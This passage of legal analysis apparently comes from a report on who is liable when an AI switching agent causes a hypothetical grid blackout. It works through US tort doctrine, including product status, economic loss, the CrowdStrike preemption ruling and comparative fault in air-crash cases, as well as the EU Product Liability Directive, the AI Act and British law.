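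A developer's lawyers would rely on litigation over jaw implants. Vitek, a small Texas company, made implants with Teflon from DuPont. Many of them broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not helped to design the implants. DuPont had also warned Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use. The integrator, with $3m in assets, could easily go bankrupt as Vitek did, leaving customers and bystanders to sue the developer. The comparison helps the developer less if its model failed at something it had advertised, such as reading network diagrams.

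Under the participation rule, a developer whose engineers spend a month helping the integrator adapt the model to switching work may be liable if the result is defective, because they took part in the integration. A developer that only provides an access key is not liable on this ground, even though the resulting agent is probably more dangerous.

### Buyers who know the danger or change the product

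A supplier does not have to warn people about dangers they should already know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's supreme court rejected a claim by a trained air-conditioning technician who had breathed a toxic gas given off by heated refrigerant, because people in his trade could be expected to know about the danger. A supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos supplier argued that its buyer, a large asbestos company, understood the risks. The court upheld the verdict against the supplier because the evidence did not establish that the buyer knew how much more dangerous this type of asbestos was than others.

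That distinction would matter to a distributor. It knows far more than the developer about breakers and knows that language models make mistakes, but it does not know that this model confuses similar labels unless somebody tells it. If the developer had seen that fault in testing, the distributor's general expertise would give the developer a weak defense. The defense also applies mainly to claims about missing warnings, so it would not necessarily defeat a claim that the model was defectively designed.

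The disabled approval step gives the developer a stronger argument. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The New York Court of Appeals held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design of a machine that was safe until the buyer altered it. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim against a forklift manufacturer because it had designed the overhead guard to come off. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people against using a machine without its guard, even when the buyer removed the guard.

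The approval step resembles the forklift guard because the integrator designed it as a setting that users could turn off, which weakens the integrator's position. The developer can argue that it had no part in the setting and that its usage policy required a qualified person to approve or watch the commands. Whether the policy is an adequate warning may depend on whether the integrator passed it on to the distributor.

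### Lost business

The claims for $90m of lost business would fail in most states even if the claimants proved a duty and a defect. In *Byrd v. English* (1903), a contractor digging in Atlanta damaged the electric company's conduits, and a printer whose presses stopped sued the contractor for lost profits. The Georgia Supreme Court refused the claim because the printer's only right to electricity came from its contract with the electric company.

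The US Supreme Court adopted the same idea for maritime law in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company renting the ship lost the use of it for about two weeks. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the company's claim, writing that the law "does not spread its protection so far."

New York's leading modern case is *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001). Part of a Manhattan office tower's wall collapsed in December 1997, and the city closed the surrounding blocks, forcing a nearby delicatessen to shut for five weeks. Chief Judge Kaye, who had written the *Strauss* opinion, held that the tower's owner owed no duty to businesses that had lost only income. She also rejected a public nuisance claim, which requires a harm different in kind from the one the whole neighborhood suffered. Strict product liability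 also excludes purely financial loss.

Courts give several reasons for the rule:

- One mistake can cause losses to an enormous number of people, and no obvious line separates the delicatessen from its suppliers and their suppliers.
- Businesses can protect themselves, as defenders of tariff limits also argue, while a developer cannot price a risk that depends on the takings of 200,000 strangers.
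- Some of the loss is only a transfer. If diners who stayed home spent a third of the $90m at the same or other restaurants the following week, the loss to society would be $60m.

The main criticism of the rule is that it draws an arbitrary line at physical damage. A restaurant can recover for a freezer of spoiled fish but not for the much larger sum it would have earned by cooking the fish, although some courts would allow the profit on the spoiled fish itself. The rule also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, since in the hypothetical blackout it exposes the developer to at most $9m of the $99m that others lost.

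New Jersey's supreme court accepted much of this criticism in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985). A fire near a leaking tank car forced the evacuation of an airline's terminal at Newark for about 12 hours, and the court let the airline sue for lost business. Claimants must belong to a group that the defendant had particular reason to foresee, which would exclude passing motorists. The distributor's customers might meet that test against the integrator, which knew whose network it was automating, but they would have difficulty meeting it against a developer that didn't know the distributor existed. Few states have followed New Jersey. In 2019 California rejected similar claims by businesses near Los Angeles over a four-month leak from a gas company's storage field.

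### The passengers who sued CrowdStrike

Federal law can preempt a state tort claim, defeating it before a court considers any of these rules. In the real case closest to the hypothetical one, customers of a transport service sued an upstream software company, and preemption decided the outcome.

The July 2024 CrowdStrike failure delayed up to 46,000 flights and canceled more than 5,100 on its first day, according to the complaint cited in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Eight passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance on behalf of everyone the outage stranded. They asked for the cost of new flights, hotels, meals and days off work. One also reported chest pains and headaches.

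In June 2025, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed *del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, a suit by airline passengers, without deciding whether the company had been careless. He relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, which blocks most state-law claims against airlines. He first reasoned that the passengers could not have brought these claims against the airlines, because rebooking, baggage handling and the care of delayed travelers are airline services.

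In Pitman's view, it made no difference that the passengers had sued a supplier, because the outcome depends on the subject of the claim, not on who the defendant is. The passengers themselves had alleged that they relied on CrowdStrike to keep planes flying on schedule. It also did not matter that CrowdStrike sells the same software to other industries. Pitman cited an earlier case in which a company that ran chat and telephone support for Delta and many other businesses had won dismissal on the same ground.

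Pitman also predicted that liability would change airline service, because security companies would adjust their products for airlines and charge them more to cover the risk. The passengers had said that their suit would help prevent future mass shutdowns, and he treated this as a concession that the suit could change how airlines protect their computers. This reasoning is very broad, and almost any important airline supplier could use it, since liability that makes a supplier more careful nearly always changes its practices or prices.

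Claims for physical injury caused by the operation of an aircraft survive. Pitman contrasted an appeals decision that let a passenger struck by a beverage cart sue the airline with another that barred a woman from suing FedEx for mistakenly delivering a package of marijuana to her. If an AI tool miscalculated a plane's weight and the plane crashed, the victims' families could still sue.

The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal on 20 May in an unpublished order that gave no reasons, so the ruling does not bind courts in later cases. Chiem (2026) reported on 4 June, in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, that the passengers had then asked all the court's judges to rehear the appeal. No decision on the request seems to be public.

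Gary Leff, a travel writer, sets out both sides' arguments in View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*. The passengers say that CrowdStrike owed everyone the same duty to test its software, and that this duty is not specific to airlines. CrowdStrike replies that their whole complaint is about flights. Leff thinks CrowdStrike has the better legal argument, but he dislikes the result, which is that Delta can sue and passengers cannot.

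Federal law is less of an obstacle for electricity customers than for airline passengers. The Federal Power Act leaves local distribution to the states, and no federal statute shields a distributor's suppliers the way the airline statute shields an airline's. A claim might still conflict with federal law if it were based on an AI agent's compliance with a mandatory grid reliability standard. Railways also have some protection, because federal law gives one agency exclusive authority over much of rail transport, but injury claims often survive.

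### What a claim could be worth

| Obstacle | Injuries ($5m) | Property damage ($4m) | Lost business ($90m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Probable in many states; doubtful in New York and Texas | Same | None in most states |
| Product status | Likely for switching commands, but unsettled | Same | No help, because strict liability excludes this loss |
| Component-part rule | Requires a defective model or substantial help with the agent | Same | Does not arise |
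| Economic loss rule | No bar | No bar | Bars nearly all of it |
| Preemption, electricity | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Preemption, if the operator were an airline | Only injuries from operating aircraft survive | Barred for mishandled baggage | Barred |

The developer could therefore owe up to $9m in tort, 30 times the $0.3m it could owe under its contract with the integrator. If it had to pay the whole $9m and could enforce an indemnity, it might recover the integrator's $3m, leaving it with a loss of $6m, or 20 years of fees. A court might also divide the $9m among the companies at fault.

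Collecting the $9m would be difficult. The property damage averages $20 a customer, so hardly anyone would sue alone. A class action could combine the claims, and so could the insurers that paid for the larger losses, as insurers did after the Texas storm. The injury claims are more practical to pursue. If 50 people shared the $5m equally, each would have $100,000 at stake. If the expert work needed to show why the model chose the wrong breaker cost $500,000, one claimant could not sensibly pay for it, but all 50 together would be spending a tenth of what they hoped to recover.

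## Liability under European Union and British law

American claimants must first persuade a judge that software is a product. From 9 December 2026, European Union (EU) law defines software as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes manufacturers pay for injuries and some property damage caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. Each member state must write it into national law.

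The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A switching agent sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. If an update or the agent's continued learning substantially changes it after 8 December 2026, it counts as a new product from the day of the change and comes under the new rules.

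### What counts as a product

Under the Directive, software is a product however the customer gets it, including through the cloud or by subscription. That defeats the argument an American developer would make, that a model running on the developer's own computers is a service. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer.

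Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover e-books, media files or bare source code. A developer might argue that a model's output is only information. That argument seems weak for an agent that opens circuit breakers itself, and stronger for a model that writes a forecast for a dispatcher to read. The rules also exclude free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If an integrator builds on such a model, the integrator is liable for the model's defects instead of the people who wrote it.

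The developer's model is probably a component of the agent. A component is any item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it. The term includes a "related service", which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the supply of live traffic data to a navigation system.

Electricity, gas and water are products too, so operators can face product liability for supplying them. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the 1985 rules to a network company after a surge damaged a householder's appliances. The company had changed the voltage, so the court treated it as the manufacturer of the power it delivered. An operator could likewise be liable without fault if an AI agent sent a surge into homes or overdosed a town's water with chlorine. A blackout probably would not make the operator liable on this basis, because no defective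 electricity reaches anyone. In the hypothetical blackout, the defective product would have to be the agent or the model.

### Who pays, and for which losses

The integrator is liable as the agent's manufacturer. The developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, injured people can also sue the importer, so a European integrator may be liable as the importer of an American model.

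Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service legally becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. The integrator built the approval step as a setting, so it presumably foresaw that someone would turn it off, and the electricity distributor therefore remains a user. If the distributor's engineers had rewritten the agent's instructions to let it operate high-voltage breakers that the integrator had blocked, the distributor would probably have become a manufacturer.

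Only individuals can claim under the Directive, although an insurer that has paid an individual can take over the claim. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover property used exclusively for work. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability, but an injured person can recover earnings lost because of the injury. The table assumes that businesses owned half of the property damaged in the blackout.

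| Loss | Amount | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' lost business | $90m | No |
| Injuries | $5m | Yes |
| Damage to private property | $2m | Yes |
| Damage to business property | $2m | No |
| The distributor's own costs | $1m | No |

The Directive therefore covers about $7m of the $100m. The 1985 rules would have covered less, because they excluded property damage below €500, and a thawed freezer rarely causes a loss that large.

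### Proving that the agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The integrator would argue that an agent that cuts off the power is unfit for its job rather than unsafe. The claimants would reply that a blackout foreseeably stops medical equipment and puts out traffic lights. The claimants' argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

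Several points in the preamble favor claimants. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a general notice that models make mistakes would not protect the developer. Foreseeable use includes some foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, which weakens the defense that one wrong order in 10,000 is normal for a language model.

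The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and it can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records. Judges can restrict who sees trade secrets. A householder could seek the developer's test results on similar breaker labels, which an integrator in private arbitration might never see.

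Second, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

The court also presumes the causal link when the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty and states that claimants can establish the difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. This could remove much of the $500,000 in expert costs that would deter an individual claimant in the United States. Defendants may rebut every presumption, so a developer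 with good logs could still show that the model proposed the right breaker and the integrator's software sent the wrong command.

### Defenses and claims between the companies

Under the Directive's version of the component-part doctrine, a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A developer should therefore avoid liability if the integrator gave the model an outdated network map.

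Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale. They cannot use this defense when the defect comes from software or updates within their control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that replaces its model every few months therefore remains exposed to liability for later defects.

A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This "development risk" defense may appeal to AI developers because models often behave in ways they did not expect, but it would not help with a fault that longer testing would have exposed.

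Each liable company owes the injured person the full amount, and a third party's conduct does not reduce it. The integrator could not cut a householder's damages by pointing to the distributor's decision to turn off the approval step. It would have to show that the agent was not defective. No contract or national law may limit what an injured person can recover, so the twelve-month caps do not affect the householder's claim.

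The caps may still matter between the companies. A manufacturer that has paid compensation can seek recourse under national law from others who are liable. A national court might still hold the integrator to its $0.3m cap against the developer, because the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. However, the Directive lets small software companies agree with the manufacturers that use their code to waive recourse. Large AI developers do not qualify, so one could infer that European law denies them such waivers.

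Claimants would therefore do best to sue the developer directly. If both the model and the agent were defective and the developer paid the whole $7m, it could recover the integrator's $3m under a valid indemnity. It would still lose $4m, about 13 times the most it could owe under its contract. If only the integrator's design was defective, the claimants would collect $3m of the $7m, unless the integrator had insurance or the distributor was also at fault.

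### Progress in the member states

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France, had taken only first steps. Five had made no public progress, including Spain and Portugal, which lost power in April 2025.

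Residents are worse off if their member state implements a directive late, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a householder might still have to sue the government for failing to implement it.

Countries may not provide more or less protection than the Directive does, except where it allows them a choice. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defense, as the Directive permits. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a looser test for when proof is too difficult, which the Directive does not clearly allow. Judges may have to decide whether those drafts are valid.

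### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, required them to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Unlike the product rules, it would have helped companies as well as people, and would have applied to any type of loss that national law compensates.

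The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Opponents of the proposal had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act were enough. They are roughly enough for a householder with a ruined freezer, but not for the businesses that lost $90m in the blackout, which still depend on national fault law and get no special help in proving what an AI system did.

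National laws differ widely on whether a business can recover lost income when its property is undamaged. Germany's Civil Code protects life, health and property against carelessness, but not income as such. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice let a poultry farmer recover for eggs that died in an incubator after a contractor cut the power line, because the eggs were property. A few years earlier, it had refused a factory's claim for lost production. French law has no such rule against pure economic loss, and France's highest civil court has allowed a factory to recover its losses after a contractor broke the gas main that supplied it. A French restaurant could therefore sue an integrator for an evening's lost takings if it could prove carelessness and a direct link to its loss.

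Germany also has a rule for network operators. When a power cut causes financial loss to low-voltage customers, courts presume that the operator was grossly negligent unless it proves otherwise. Most American customers lose because they must prove gross negligence themselves. The German rule also caps compensation for such losses at €5,000 per customer and, for a network with 200,000 customers, €4m in total. German businesses would have a much easier case than those in Texas but could collect only a small part of $90m.

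### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, but it does not give victims a right to compensation. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, these include safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heat or electricity. Railways and aviation mostly follow their own safety laws, which are to incorporate the Act's requirements.

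The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI that works as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An integrator could therefore launch its agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years if it did not significantly change the design.

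It is unclear whether a switching agent is a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only to improve efficiency or automate routine work do not qualify unless their failure would be dangerous. An agent that can energize a line under repair seems to qualify. But the original Act's preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. On that reading, software that runs the grid could fall outside rules that cover the software that monitors it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category "a narrow gateway".

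If the agent is high-risk, the integrator must manage its risks, test it, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes the operator's duties. The distributor must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. The Act does not require a person to approve every switching order. A trained dispatcher who watches the agent and can stop it might be enough, but running the agent all night with nobody watching would not comply.

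According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an operator also takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An electricity distributor that bought a tool for drafting switching plans and connected it to live breakers could become the tool's provider under the Act.

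The Act also requires the integrator and the developer to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will provide so that the integrator can comply. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, stresses in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that this requirement covers suppliers of any input to a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments expressly name AI models and add fines of up to €15m or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for large companies that do not comply.

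A related provision applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may use its system that way. A ban like Google's on high-risk activities could qualify for that exception. The rule on written agreements has no similar exception, so a ban might not excuse a developer whose model an integrator uses in a high-risk agent. The developer would argue that it never agreed to supply a model for that purpose.

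### How a breach would count in a damages claim

Under the new product rules, an agent that breaks a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective if the requirement was meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Missing logs are enough to trigger this presumption if the law required the agent to keep them. The integrator would then have to prove that its agent was safe, even though the missing logs might have been its evidence.

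The product rules do not apply to the distributor's failure to supervise the agent, but fault law does. In Germany, someone who breaks a statute that protects individuals is liable for the resulting harm if at fault, though courts have yet to decide which parts of the AI Act count as such a statute. Elsewhere, a judge could treat breaching the Act as evidence of carelessness.

The AI Act may not require a report on a ten-hour blackout. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes the definition of the serious incidents that providers must report. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", and this disruption ended when the power came back. A report would still be required if the blackout caused serious injury or serious damage to property, and claimants could ask a court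 to order the integrator to disclose it.

For almost a year from 9 December 2026, people will be able to sue over defective AI under the new product rules, but the high-risk duties will not yet apply. Claimants in that period will have to rely on other safety laws or the other presumptions.

### British product liability and negligence

Northern Ireland must also adopt the new Directive, according to *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 rules. The Act makes producers liable without fault for defective goods, components and electricity. Whether software delivered over the internet counts as goods is unsettled, so a British householder faces much the same argument as an American one.

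The 1987 Act covers injury and damage to private property, but not lost business. It also excludes property claims of £275 or less, which would rule out most claims for spoiled food. An electricity supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the power was generated. A surge that an agent caused later, on the local network, would therefore probably fall outside the Act, unlike the one in the German case.

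The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the Act in 2025. The review includes software and AI, and the Commission planned to consult on reforms in the second half of 2026. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a draft statement in January 2026 on how existing English law applies to harm caused by AI. Reed and colleagues cite the draft in discussing whether an AI system resembles a human agent.

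Businesses would have to sue in negligence. The leading case, *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), arose when a contractor's digger cut the cable to a Birmingham steelworks, which lost power for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but refused £1,767 for the profit on four more batches that the works could not melt. Some American courts would make the same distinction between a restaurant's spoiled fish and its other lost profits.

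### Unfair terms between British businesses

An English buyer can challenge a liability cap by arguing that it was unreasonable when the parties signed, whereas an American buyer usually has to show that the supplier behaved very badly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can limit its liability for other losses from negligence, or for breach of its own standard terms, only if it proves that the limit is reasonable. For a cap set at a fixed sum, the court considers what the supplier could afford and whether it could have bought insurance.

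In *St Albans v. International Computers* (1996), a supplier's software overstated the number of local taxpayers, and the council set its tax too low. The council lost about £1.3m, but the contract capped liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50m of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed but reduced the damages. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the same court upheld a cap at the price of the software. Both companies were experienced, and the buyer had negotiated and used similar terms itself.

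A utility that negotiated its contract through lawyers looks more like the buyer in *Watford*, while a small water company that clicked "I agree" looks more like the council. If the distributor defeated the $2m cap, it could claim its full $10m but would still collect little more than the integrator's $3m. The developer would be a better target because it can pay, but the distributor has no contract with it. The integrator does have a contract with the developer, but the 1977 Act may not help. The Act generally does not apply when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, and the developer's terms may choose another country's law.

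### Self-driving vehicles

Britain has a different scheme for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays for the injuries and property damage. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the accident, but does not have to identify the company to blame or prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

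The insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder who knowingly makes prohibited changes to the software or fails to install a safety-critical update. It must still compensate other victims, and may then be able to recover the money from the policyholder. If the same scheme covered switching agents, a distributor that turned off the approval step could lose its insurance, but injured people would still be paid.

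The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts legal responsibility for how a vehicle drives itself from the person in the driving seat to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer. Each authorized vehicle must have such an entity. The government may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, an assessment that Reed and colleagues compare to a driving test. The regulator can fine the entity or suspend the authorization. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding while the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when it gives proper warning. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

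The 2024 Act does not make the authorized entity automatically liable for damages. An insurer seeking to recover what it paid must still prove negligence or a defect. This is easier for a car than for a switching agent, because a car is plainly a product even if the fault is in its software.

If a self-driving taxi hit a pedestrian at a junction that the blackout had left dark, the taxi's insurer would pay the pedestrian. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the taxi's developer, the electricity distributor or the integrator, if the pedestrian could have sued them. Passengers who missed work because the taxis stopped running would get nothing under either Act.

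## How courts divide a loss among several responsible parties

British law requires that victims of self-driving cars be compensated first, leaving the companies to argue about blame afterwards. In the United States, one trial often has to settle both compensation and blame. After the hypothetical blackout, jurors would hear the distributor blame the agent, the integrator blame the distributor for turning off the approval step, and the developer blame the other two. They would have to decide who caused the harm and assign each company a percentage of the fault. State law then determines whether an injured person can collect the whole award from one company.

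### From cause to percentages

A company's conduct is a factual cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Several companies can meet this test at once. The grid industry's reliability council, NERC, judged that each cause it had identified for the 2003 blackout was necessary for it to happen (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004). A company therefore can't disprove causation by showing that somebody else also made a mistake. If two faults would each have caused a blackout alone, courts generally treat both as causes, since otherwise neither company would be liable.

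The test is harder to apply to the disabled approval step. Suppose the agent proposed ten wrong orders during trials, while the step was still on. If dispatchers rejected nine of them, a dispatcher would probably have stopped the order that caused the blackout. If they rejected only three, the dispatcher would more likely than not have approved it, so turning off the step did not cause the blackout, however reckless it was. The claimants would then need to rely on another failing, such as connecting the agent to live breakers.

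Courts also limit liability to the kinds of harm that a careful company would have foreseen. These include a fall on a dark staircase during a ten-hour power outage, but almost certainly not the drowning of a resident who went swimming to pass the time.

A later act by someone else can break the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm if the act was extraordinary enough. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver had an epileptic seizure, crashed into a badly protected road excavation and injured a worker. The New York Court of Appeals let the worker recover from the contractor because a proper barrier would have guarded against the danger of a car entering the site. The integrator would face the same reasoning because it built an approval step that users could turn off. Its defense would be stronger if it had told the distributor about the wrong-breaker fault and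 the distributor's managers had then knowingly run the agent unsupervised.

Jurors then assign each party a percentage of the fault, a method called comparative fault. They have no formula, but they usually consider how dangerous each party's conduct was, what the party knew, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. A claimant's own carelessness counts too. If a driver with $100,000 of injuries was 20 percent at fault for entering a dark junction too fast, the award falls to $80,000. Texas bars recovery by a claimant who was more than half at fault, and a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still bar recovery by a claimant with any fault.

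### When one defendant cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, each liable defendant owes the claimant the whole award, while under several liability each owes only its own percentage. The difference matters mainly when a defendant cannot pay. If one company is bankrupt, the other defendants must cover its share under joint and several liability, but under several liability the claimant does not recover that share.

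Suppose a customer has $40,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $60,000 in pain and suffering. The integrator is 25 percent at fault and has no money.

| State | Rule in an ordinary negligence case | Collects if fault is distributor 60%, developer 15% | Collects if fault is distributor 30%, developer 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Each defendant owes the whole award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
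| Texas | Only a defendant more than 50% at fault owes the whole award | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| California | Each owes all the financial loss but only its share of pain and suffering | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Florida | Each owes only its share | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Oddly, the customer here recovers less under the Texas rule when fault is spread more evenly, even though the injury and the bankrupt company are the same.

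In 1986, a small plane hit an Aeromexico jet over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury Blames FAA, Small Plane Pilot for Cerritos Crash* reports that jurors held the Federal Aviation Administration and the small plane's pilot equally responsible and cleared the airline. The pilot's estate had only $1.2m, too little to cover its share. Where defendants are jointly liable, a solvent defendant like the US government has to pay what such an estate can't.

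### Claims between the defendants

A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others as contribution. It can sometimes recover everything through indemnity, even without a contract, if it was liable only for someone else's wrong. A shop that sold a sealed, defective appliance can usually pass the whole loss to the manufacturer. A distributor that was itself careless cannot, so contribution matters more to it.

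Courts long refused contribution altogether, under a rule that an English court established in 1799 and Florida followed until 1975. Many American states replaced it with a model law that split liability equally among the defendants, whatever their degrees of fault. An equal split of the $9m of injuries and property damage in the blackout would be $3m each. Florida amended its version to use percentages of fault instead.

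The right to contribution has two limits that would hurt the distributor. The other company must generally also be liable to the injured person, so the distributor gets nothing from a developer that owed the victims no duty. The model law also denies contribution to anyone who caused the harm "willfully or wantonly". In an American blackout, the distributor owes its customers money only if it was grossly negligent, and the developer would argue that the same finding bars the distributor's claim.

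### The Cali air crash

That argument came up after American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The pilots wanted to fly toward a radio beacon called Rozo. Their charts identified it by the letter R, so they entered "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, Romeo, and turned the plane east toward the Andes. The pilots noticed and turned back, but the plane had kept descending. Honeywell made the computer, and Jeppesen supplied its navigation data and the charts.

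In September 1997, Judge Stanley Marcus ruled that the pilots had committed willful misconduct, which lifted the treaty limit on what American Airlines owed passengers. American and its insurers paid victims and families about $300m, and the airline sued its two suppliers for contribution. Both suppliers replied that a willful wrongdoer has no right to contribution. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20*, Highsmith (1998) refused to end the case on that ground. The judge reasoned that reckless conduct does not always bar contribution in Florida, and that American was liable only as the pilots' employer, since nothing in the record suggested that the airline itself was at fault.

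The distributor could rely on the first of those reasons but perhaps not the second. If a dispatcher turned off the approval step against company policy, the distributor's position resembles American's. If its managers decided to turn it off, the fault is the company's own.

According to CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned*, an appeals court later overturned the finding against the pilots and a $565,000 award to one family because a jury should have decided who was to blame. The contribution claims then went to a nine-week trial. American argued that Jeppesen had stored the Rozo beacon in a different file from most others. CBS News reported that the suppliers answered that the pilots could have called it up correctly. In June 2000 the jurors put 75 percent of the fault on American, 17 percent on Jeppesen and 8 percent on Honeywell. Some later accounts give 60, 30 and 10 percent, but reports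 from the time, including Flight International and Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash*, give 17 and 8 percent for the suppliers.

If the judge had applied those percentages to the full $300m, Jeppesen would have owed $51m and Honeywell $24m. Further hearings were to set the amounts, and the final sums do not seem to be public. Still, the verdict is probably the best American precedent for a claim over a switching agent that confuses two similar breaker labels, because the jury assigned the suppliers a quarter of the fault for a misleading label even though the operator's staff had made serious mistakes.

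A supplier's share can be much larger when the operator's staff had little chance to catch the fault. USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people aboard. The airline settled with the families of 117 passengers and then sued Parker-Hannifin, which made the rudder control unit. Parker-Hannifin blamed the airline and Boeing. Jurors put 75 percent of the responsibility on Parker-Hannifin, exposing it to between $158m and $300m (Wilcox 2002, *Flight 427 crash tied to rudder*). The parties settled before the court fixed a figure (*USAirways, Inc. v. Parker-Hannifin Corp.*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania).

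In both cases the airline compensated families before its dispute with its suppliers ended. A distributor could do the same, provided it can afford to wait several years for its money.

### The driver and Tesla

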